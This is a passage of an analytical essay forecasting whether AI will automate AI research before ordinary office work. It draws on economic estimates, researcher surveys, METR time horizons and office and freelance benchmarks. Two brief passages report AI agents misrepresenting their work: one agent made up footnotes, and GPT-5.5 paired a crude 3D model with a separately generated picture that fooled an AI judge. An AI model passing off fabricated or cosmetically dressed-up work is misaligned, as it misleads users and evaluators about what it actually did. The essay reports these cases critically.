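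Their essay also describes models trained by reinforcement learning as very competent at the narrow tasks they practised and poor at unfamiliar ones, which counts against the 2025 argument about science. If that stays true, a company could train an AI to do its research without making it much good at payroll. Erdil and colleagues expect this to change. They think richer and more varied training will produce models with general skills, which can then learn from their own successes and failures on the job as people do. On that assumption, the first AI to master engineering could do most office work easily.

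AI research may need less of this breadth than commercial software does. Engineers at a software firm have to understand hospitals, shops or banks to build programs for them, while researchers at an AI company mostly build tools for themselves and train models that are scored on metrics the researchers chose. They still have to coordinate and plan, but they can arrange their work to suit their AI agents, whereas a hospital won't rearrange its work to suit a software supplier.

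Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to AI companies for training, and currently focuses on software engineering, so it has a commercial interest in the belief that models lack rich environments to practise in. That doesn't make the belief wrong, and one of the company's investors, Patel, expects AI to master AI research first. Mechanize's *Software Engineer*, a more recent job advertisement, still describes models as good at narrow coding but failing at the complex parts of the work that require judgement.

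### Which kind of automation is worth more

In their 2025 article, Erdil and Barnett also argue that R&D of all kinds creates less economic value than people assume, so most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary work. This could be true whichever kind of work AI masters first.

Erdil and Barnett start from US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About 0.8 percentage points of that came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that remains after economists account for additional labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to R&D that private firms paid for. Using a 2023 estimate by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 points to public R&D. R&D therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Additional machines,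 buildings and other capital account for about half of the growth, and the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job.

Economists measure an input's effect on output by its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of labour in the United States at about 0.6, and think it is probably about five times that of R&D. On these figures, a 10% increase in labour would raise output by about 6%, and a 10% increase in R&D would raise it by a little over 1%. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D.

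Official figures may miss many of the benefits of research, because a discovery at one firm can help many others. To allow for this, Erdil and Barnett made the most generous assumption, that R&D explains all growth in total factor productivity. Estimates from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues then imply an elasticity of about 0.3 for R&D, still only half that of labour.

These averages come from a period in which people did the research, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if the amount of research on one technology rose a thousandfold in a year. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that only automated R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they doubt that automated AI research would speed up AI progress dramatically, partly because experiments need computing power and partly because earlier automation of research tasks brought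 only modest gains.

The value argument doesn't settle which work AI will automate first. A company might automate its own research in 2028, use the resulting models to automate accountancy in 2029, and still earn nearly all its money from accountants' employers. But value affects the order indirectly, because companies train models for work that pays. Erdil and Barnett expected AI companies to profit more from agents that use browsers and business software than from models that help with research in biology or medicine. They also pointed out that a firm captures only part of the benefit of its own R&D, which gives it less reason to automate that work.

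That last point applies less to AI companies, which can keep a better training method secret for a while and sell the resulting model straight away. Governments may also want automated research early, because better AI, chips and cyber weapons add to a country's power out of proportion to their share of the economy.

### What AI researchers expected for their own job

In surveys, AI researchers have predicted that their own job will be automated very late. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, about a fifth of those contacted, responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Some of the questions were about when machines would be able to do a whole occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. One group estimated the number of years until this had a 50% chance of being possible,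 and another estimated the chance that it would be possible within a fixed number of years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the median answers.

| Occupation | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |

The two groups agreed on the order but disagreed widely about AI researchers. The first group's median answer was a 50% chance within 50 years, and the second group's was 10%. Grace and colleagues also combined the two kinds of answer and divided respondents by where they had gone to university. The median estimate for AI researchers was 80 years among respondents educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. For surgeons it was between 31 and 46 years. AI researchers came last of the four occupations in every region.

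The 2023 round was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 774 received the questions about occupations. Respondents expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in about 12 years, surgeons some time after 2050 and, as before, AI researchers later still.

Respondents to the same survey gave earlier dates for single tasks. They gave even odds that AI could replicate a good machine-learning paper by 2035, and that it could carry out a study and write a publishable paper by 2042. These two tasks cover much of what an AI researcher does, yet the date for the whole job was at least eight years later than the date for the second task. One reason may be that the survey supplied a one-sentence research question for the publishable paper, whereas researchers also have to choose their questions. Respondents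 generally gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have imagined more physical work when asked about occupations, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the survey told them to consider only feasibility.

At least one of these forecasts was far off. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, but OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. People who were off by 24 years on a task so close to their own field may have been as far off about their own jobs. The surveys are best read as a record of what experts believed before AI agents could do much research.

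Experts might have placed their own job late for good reasons. Like Erdil and Barnett, they may have thought it requires nearly every ability a machine could have. They may also know the difficulties of their own job better than those of surgery, which they see from outside. If surgeons answered the same questions and put surgery last, that would favour the second explanation.

Some respondents may have disliked the idea of being replaced. In 2023, they skipped the question about when AI researchers would become fully automatable more often than any other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But 90% of those who saw it still answered, against an average of 96% for other questions, and the rest may have skipped it because it was hard. Respondents also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. "Computer and Mathematical" jobs, the category that includes their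 own, received the most answers (91), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77). Respondents had just been asked about AI researchers, which may have brought that job to mind.

Experts surveyed in 2016 don't seem to have expected automated AI research to lead quickly to the automation of everything else. Their median forecast was 50 years until AI researchers' work could be automated and 90 years until all human labour could be. AI Impacts reports that respondents also gave a median of 100 years for an occupation they thought would be among the last. All labour can't be automatable before every occupation is, so these medians are hard to treat as one consistent forecast.

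The surveys are of limited use in this dispute because truck driving, surgery and retail sales are not remote office jobs. The closest comparison is a separate 2016 question about when AI would serve bank customers by telephone as well as a human operator does. The median answer was 8.2 years, far less than 50, but the question covered a single service rather than a whole occupation.

The forecasts for AI researchers have also moved more than the others. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare estimates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, using respondents who were asked to name a year. With extreme answers removed, the average date for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier in the fourteen months between the surveys. The date for surgeons moved six years earlier and the date for retail salespeople three and a half, while the date for truck drivers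 hardly changed. AI research was still last of the four, but by a smaller margin. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in October 2025 that another survey had been done in 2024 and that its results would follow.

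## The view that engineering will be automated and research judgement will not

The surveys asked when AI could take over an AI researcher's whole job. Some people in the field doubt that this question has a single answer, because they expect AI to take over the engineering within a few years while people keep deciding what is worth trying.

Nathan Lambert makes a detailed case for this view in the newsletter Interconnects. He runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on open AI research, and used to lead post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI. (Post-training is the later part of training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.) He had often been surprised to hear leading researchers at AI companies say that AI would soon be better than them at their jobs. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, suggests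 that they are reacting to how fast models are improving at engineering. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering large systems of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but thinks it won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

On this view, engineering will be automated first because so much of it has a clear score. Engineers can measure training speed by how many pieces of text each chip processes per second, and the expense of running a product by the cost per answer. Agents can test thousands of changes against such measures. Lambert expects them to approach the chips' physical limits, and the cost of a given level of ability to fall almost exponentially.

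He also expects good ideas to become more valuable. Today, the field's best researchers are known for making their ideas work in huge, complicated computing systems. If agents do that engineering, a person with a good idea and little engineering skill can compete again.

### Why judgement would lag

Lambert had given the reasons in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Agents do well when they have one number to improve. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, lets agents run experiments on GPUs to lower a model's test loss. But people do not always find a model with a lower loss more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model elsewhere. In a later essay on benchmarks, Lambert (2026) wrote: "Hill-climbing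 is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a score in small steps.

Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can keep thirty or forty busy, but few could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Having another model think of the tasks may not help much, because similar models tend to propose similar things. Finally, a company's leaders decide who gets its computing power. Lambert thinks they will let agents run experiments that cost less than $1 million a day, but won't give them free use of billions of dollars' worth of chips. This limit is more about authority than ability, and executives could lift it if they came to trust their AI more than their staff.

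Lambert uses "lossy" to mean that AI does improve AI, but with so much friction that progress looks more linear than explosive. Further improvements also take larger and larger gains in efficiency. With *b* = 0.10 in the earlier formula for excess loss, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the excess loss by only about a fifth, and halving it takes about a thousandfold gain. Large engineering gains might therefore do little more than keep progress at its present pace.

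Lambert has changed his view of which work AI will take over. In April 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* described machine-learning research as a matter of poking around in data, building intuition and launching big runs on a hunch. Lambert thought working with the data would not be easy for AI. He also asked why models that knew so much had made no discoveries, an objection that the mathematical results of 2026 have made out of date. By October 2026 he thought it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models.

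That is a large concession, because choosing data and architectures takes research taste. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better designs to recent progress in pretraining. If AI takes over choosing both, it takes over much of what has made pretraining better since 2019. The work Lambert still reserves for people is mainly inventing new kinds of model, such as one that keeps learning after its release, and balancing many goals at once.

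### What researchers say about their own work

AI researchers commonly distinguish having ideas from carrying them out. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. All eight expected automation over the next five years to be mainly in implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than in forming hypotheses or analysing results.

They disagreed about how much difference this would make. Two expected agents to run experiments from a plain-language description, which might cover half or more of their own current work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The remaining four fell in between. Even the optimists seem to have been too cautious about timing, since OpenAI's automated research intern arrived about two years later and does much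 of what they described.

Hours saved are a poor guide to how much of the job remains, though, because AI could take over most of a researcher's week without doing the high-level planning. Owen's participants spent relatively little time on this planning but considered it crucial to a project's success. They disagreed about how formulaic detailed planning is, and some supervisors already hand a project idea to someone else to work out.

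In a larger study a year later, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Seventeen described a sequence in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and executing them, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is checking ideas, because a model can easily produce a hundred but may not be able to identify the three good ones.

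The participants disagreed about the last step. A scientist at a leading company said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of the field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Most of the researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to automated research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

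Company researchers told Field and colleagues that working inside the companies had let them see earlier objections fail. Some of them also said that strong believers often leave academia to join these companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. These explanations could all be right, so the split is weak evidence of who is correct. The sample was also far from random, since ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants.

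These interviews support Lambert on the order in which AI will take over research tasks, but they offer much less support for a long wait before it takes over the last one. Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed described a sequence that ends with AI making discoveries, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

### A long period of human direction

According to Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, by late 2025 people in many debates about AI progress assumed AI 2027's order of events, in which AI automates research engineering first and AI research later. Lambert disagrees with others about what happens after engineering is automated. Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz expect AI to automate the rest of the research and then surpass people at everything else. Erdil and colleagues expect AI to automate the rest of the research only when it can do nearly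 anything a person can do at a computer. Lambert expects a long stretch in which people direct the work and machines carry it out, with no event that ends it. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) argues that AI does not cross thresholds such as "AI researcher" all at once, because its abilities are so unlike a person's, and that some tasks will always remain. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition.

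This dispute is partly about how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. A reader defending AI 2027 in a comment on Lambert's April 2025 essay pointed out that AI 2027 also treats the coder as much less capable than the researcher. In the reader's summary of the forecast, people working without AI would need about five years to get from one to the other, but superhuman coders would make progress about five times as fast, so the step would take about a year. The reader thought a threefold speed-up more likely, which gives 20 months. Lambert gives no figures of his own, but if the step would take people twenty years and the coders only doubled the pace, people would still direct the research for a decade.

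Depending on the definition, AI could become a Superhuman AI Researcher even if Lambert is right about judgement. Under the looser definition, it only has to be preferable to top researchers without AI, who would have to write and debug everything by hand. A company might well prefer ten thousand AI engineers with mediocre ideas, even though it would do better still with good researchers directing them. Under the stricter definition, AI must also match the taste of the best human researcher, which Lambert doesn't expect any time soon.

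Forecasts by the three researchers on Patel's September podcast show how this could affect the order in which AI becomes superhuman at AI research and at other work. The table is based on a summary that Lambert had GPT-6 Astra write, and its times are counted from the interview.

| | Does ordinary office work for a month | Makes AI researchers 10 times as productive | Beats top experts at all computer work |
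|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | 1–2 years | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |
| Millidge | about 3 years | about 2 years is plausible | about 5 years, perhaps longer |
| Schulman | about 1 year, unevenly | about 2 years | 3–4 years |

O'Neill's answers fit Lambert's view best. He expects AI to do ordinary office work years before it makes researchers ten times as productive, because researchers still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. But Zhang (张) gives a different account of the discussion in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), reporting that all three found a tenfold gain within two years credible.

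### Does judgement grow with other abilities?

AI systems probably get better at choosing the next experiment in a familiar line of work as they get better at everything else. An agent that spends two days debugging a training run has to decide repeatedly what to check next. Companies can also train models on the outcomes of small experiments. In an interview with Field and colleagues, one company scientist recalled that until fairly recently models could not even rank their own answers.

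Inventing a new kind of model may be harder to automate. Zhang reports that O'Neill gives the origin of GPT as an example. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text. O'Neill attributes that idea to human intuition rather than to optimisation. A company can score thousands of small experiments a month, but it may see only one result this important in several years, which is far too few to train on. However, people have had no more examples to learn from, and most researchers never have such an idea either. An AI with ordinary research judgement might still find one by making many more attempts, if somebody could afford to test them at a large enough scale.

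Schulman meant a different kind of judgement when he said that people's last role would be to define what they want. He said that post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in many situations. People could keep that role even if AI did all the research.

Patel used to share some of Lambert's doubts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. Patel's later argument from mathematics doesn't show that models have gained this ability, but they may not need it to discover how to give it to their successors, just as engineers who couldn't fly built aeroplanes. Lacking it would still slow them down, because an agent that can't learn on the job carries over from one experiment to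 the next only what somebody wrote down.

The evidence so far favours the view that much of AI's research judgement will improve gradually along with its engineering. There is little evidence about rare inventions, as some people who expect fast progress admit. Jack Clark, for example, has written in Import AI that he is very confident AI will keep getting better at engineering, but that there is little evidence of it contributing at the frontier of science.

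### What to look for by the end of 2027

Lambert's dates for automated pretraining research run from late 2028 to late 2029. If he is right, the change should be well under way but unfinished by the end of 2027. The cost of a given level of AI ability should have fallen steeply, and researchers should be running many more experiments. When they step in to help an agent, the reason should less often be broken code and more often a pointless choice of experiment. AI companies should still be competing for people with a record of good ideas.

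Heavier use of agents would do little to show which of the three positions is right, since all three predict it. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), JS Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had been doubling every month. Denain took this as a sign that they probably get a lot of value from it, but not as strong evidence that AI will soon do the whole job.

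Lambert's view conflicts most clearly with that of Lifland and colleagues, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If none has appeared by the end of that year, their forecast will have failed, but the result will support Erdil and colleagues as much as Lambert, because they also expect the last parts of research to be automated late. Another test is OpenAI's target of building, by March 2028, an automated researcher that sets its own questions. Lambert's view suggests that the company will either miss this target or meet it with a system whose questions stay close to work that people have already begun.

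Lambert has said he would change his mind if AI's own imagination produced foundational breakthroughs. It may be hard to tell whether a person or an AI had the idea, as the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof shows. An AI company could make this easier by recording who or what proposed each experiment before running it. If the agents' proposals then led to as many lasting improvements as those of its senior researchers, using the same computing power, it would be hard to maintain that AI can't exercise research judgement.

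## How uneven AI ability is between AI research and other work

All three positions depend on how far AI's ability in software and machine learning exceeds its ability elsewhere. The usual measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model can finish a week of programming but only five minutes of bookkeeping, AI research has a long lead. If it can instead finish two days of bookkeeping, the lead is small and could disappear before AI can do all of either job.

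### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

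A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any two hours of office work. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The professionals it timed had little context for the tasks, like a new hire or a freelancer, and probably took longer than someone who knew the project. Even among these tasks, success varies a lot. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

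The horizon also shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In METR's formula, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by a fixed factor, which averaged about 1.8 on its 2025 tasks. Going from even odds (50% success) to 4 to 1 (80%) therefore requires halving the task's length about 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The same formula gives that model a 99% horizon of only 12 minutes, though METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such a high rate properly.

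Horizons have grown exponentially, doubling every 196 days since 2019 according to METR (2026), and faster than that since 2024. By May 2026 the tasks were too short for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so fast, but there is no sign of this yet.

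### METR's comparison of fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated how long people need for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks with public scores, to test whether other kinds of work follow the same pattern. The best models of early 2025 had similar time horizons on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. These ranged from 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months.

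In tests of computer use, where an agent has to operate websites or ordinary desktop programs, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter, or a minute or two. It was growing about as fast as the others, so METR described computer use as roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved the slowest, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

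The comparison has large gaps. Many benchmarks published only an overall score, so METR had to assume that their tasks get harder with length at the same rate as its own software tasks. The result for computer use came from just two benchmarks. METR also noted that hardly any benchmark covers the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It had too few short-horizon fields to tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. The comparison has no direct data on work such as payroll or insurance claims, so computer use has to serve as a stand-in.

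### From a gap to a delay

Suppose an AI can complete 32-hour programming tasks but only one-hour bookkeeping tasks. Its bookkeeping horizon has to double five times to reach 32 hours. If it doubles every four months, bookkeeping will reach programming's present level in 20 months. In general, the delay is log<sub>2</sub>(*G*) × *T*, where *G* is the ratio of the longer horizon to the shorter one and *T* is the doubling time in the field that is behind.

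| Horizon in the other field | Doublings needed | Delay if *T* is 2 months | Delay if *T* is 4 months | Delay if *T* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times shorter | 3 | 6 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 32 times shorter | 5 | 10 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 100 times shorter | 6.6 | 13 months | 27 months | 47 months |

A large gap in ability can therefore mean a fairly short wait. At a four-month doubling time, going from a 32-fold gap to a 100-fold one adds only about seven months to the wait. The doubling time matters more, and people who expect automated research to speed up AI progress will assume a short one. They can accept METR's 2025 gap in full and still expect computer use to be only about a year behind.

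Anson Ho of Epoch AI takes about two hours to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack. In February 2026, the agents that Ho tried failed at this task, and one of them made up the footnotes. Ho noted that agents with a five-hour time horizon in software might have a horizon of only three minutes in computer use. Getting from three minutes to two hours takes 5.3 doublings. At Ho's rough figure of two doublings a year, agents would reach two hours in October 2028, a little later than Ho's own forecast of even odds by mid-2028. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would get there in September 2027.

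Different reliability requirements can cause a delay even when AI is equally able at both kinds of work. If a company will use an AI researcher that succeeds half the time but wants a payroll agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the formula for the odds of success puts payroll 7.7 doublings behind, or over two years at 3.6 months per doubling. This estimate extrapolates METR's curve well beyond the data, but it explains how an AI could seem equally good at two jobs and still be usable in only one.

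### Testing the calculation

The calculation assumes that both fields grow at the same rate, which clearly wasn't true of self-driving. With a doubling every 20 months, a 32-fold gap takes more than eight years to make up, and software moves further ahead in the meantime. Robotics, by contrast, has recently sped up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control system's odds of beating a fixed older one. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. A forecast made in August from the earlier rate would have been far too low by November.

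Sudden jumps are possible partly because a single fault can hold back a whole field. The developers of OSWorld, one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking might remove most of those failures at once. But METR doubted that clicking was the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on the other benchmark, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of its image.

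The calculation also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming this. Among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows a similar pattern, AI should have closed much of the 2025 gap there quickly, and the rest will take longer.

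Measurement error is a smaller problem. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in the human times and found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so an error of this size in one field would change the delay by about five months at a four-month doubling time.

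Comparing tidy tasks with messy ones is a more serious mistake. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the length of real internal tasks that agents complete at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These are one commentator's estimates, and staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, nearly as large as the gap METR found between programming and computer use. Anyone who compares AI's score on tidy programming tasks with its success at real office work will therefore mistake part of the difference between tests and real work for a lead in AI research.

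The time horizon doesn't apply to some kinds of work, because no single task length separates what AI can do from what it can't. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. They can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The calculation therefore can't give a delay for this kind of work.

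### One general ability, or many?

If nearly all the differences between AI models came from one general ability, any model with an advantage in mathematics would have a similar advantage in law, bookkeeping and reading charts. No company could then build an AI that was excellent at research but poor at payroll, and AI would master both at about the same time unless one was much harder.

Epoch AI's capabilities index uses a statistical model of this sort. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability. They gave each AI model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, then found the values that best fit all the known scores. The predicted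 score is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C*−*D*)</sup>), so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

The index can't prove that a general ability exists, because it assumes that one number can describe each model. Better evidence comes from methods that use the scores to work out how many numbers are needed. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) for about a hundred publicly available language models. One number per model accounted for most of the variation in their scores, and three accounted for nearly all.

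The leading models of 2026 fit a single scale less neatly. Lee breaks Epoch AI's index down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. If one ability explained all the scores, the same model would lead in both. These differences are small, however. Astra's overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was four points, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166 instead of 164 in *The Epoch Brief*. This much specialisation might put one field a few months ahead of another.

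But a strong common factor is also compatible with a long delay. If every new model were exactly as good at bookkeeping as the models of two years earlier were at programming, a single number would predict both skills, but bookkeeping would always be two years behind. In Epoch AI's formula, bookkeeping would have a higher *D*. So the case for "around the same time" also requires the premise that the hardest parts of AI research are at least about as difficult for AI as the hardest parts of other office work. Erdil and Barnett argued for this premise by pointing to the skills that the jobs share. The benchmark statistics aren't evidence for or against it, because no benchmark covers the whole of either job.

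The choice of benchmarks probably also makes the common factor look stronger than it is. Researchers like tests that a program can score easily, and AI companies train their models with the same kind of scoring, so results on such tests tend to rise together. An Epoch AI study found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that work with less easily checked answers may not have seen the same speed-up. Skills that are hard to score, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing, hardly appear in the data, so agreement among benchmarks is weak evidence about AI ability in those skills.

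### Tests of office and freelance work

AI now does better than many professionals on short, well-specified office tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts and tests, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they averaged about 37%, and that most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models scored below the accountants' average. The accountants were licensed professionals who presumably get far more than 37% of their usual work right, so their score suggests that the test was unlike that work.

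A full working day is harder for AI agents. The ORGWorld benchmark tests them on simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. A company would soon dismiss an employee who failed three days in ten, but it could already use an agent with that record for part of the work if someone checked it.

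In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart.

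Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a human coworker had submitted them, so meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean doing 65% of the job. They had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and again found that none met the standard for employees.

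Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of projects that clients paid freelancers to do. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, and the median project took 11.5 hours of human work. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

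When the test came out about eight months earlier, the best score was 2.5%. The odds of success have since risen sevenfold, and at the same rate AI would succeed on half of the projects after another seven months, in early 2027. It will probably take longer, because part of the rise came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work, and because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while the other two had $50. The projects also lean towards 3D design, architecture, video and audio, so a low score is weak evidence about claims handling, which involves mostly text and forms.

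The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the AI models almost correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture made separately with an image generator. To catch this, the judge would have had to inspect the 3D model in the right program, and AI is still weak at this kind of computer use. This is direct evidence that automated scoring can make AI's work look much closer to professional quality than it is.

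### Mathematics, visual work and robots

Mathematics is at the other extreme. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The test supplies the problems, so the score doesn't show whether AI could have chosen them itself.

Visual work is still a weak point for AI. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's attempts at freelance projects: a redesigned engagement ring, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a floor plan with pictures of a new bathroom. They were better than earlier models' attempts, but no client would have accepted them as finished work. The ring, for example, looked good except for its prongs, which were carelessly rounded off.

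Computer use has improved a great deal since METR's comparison. In early 2025, agents struggled with tasks that took a person a minute or two. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, working for about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and worked for about 75 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 is a new version of the benchmark, so these scores don't show how much of the gap with programming remains.

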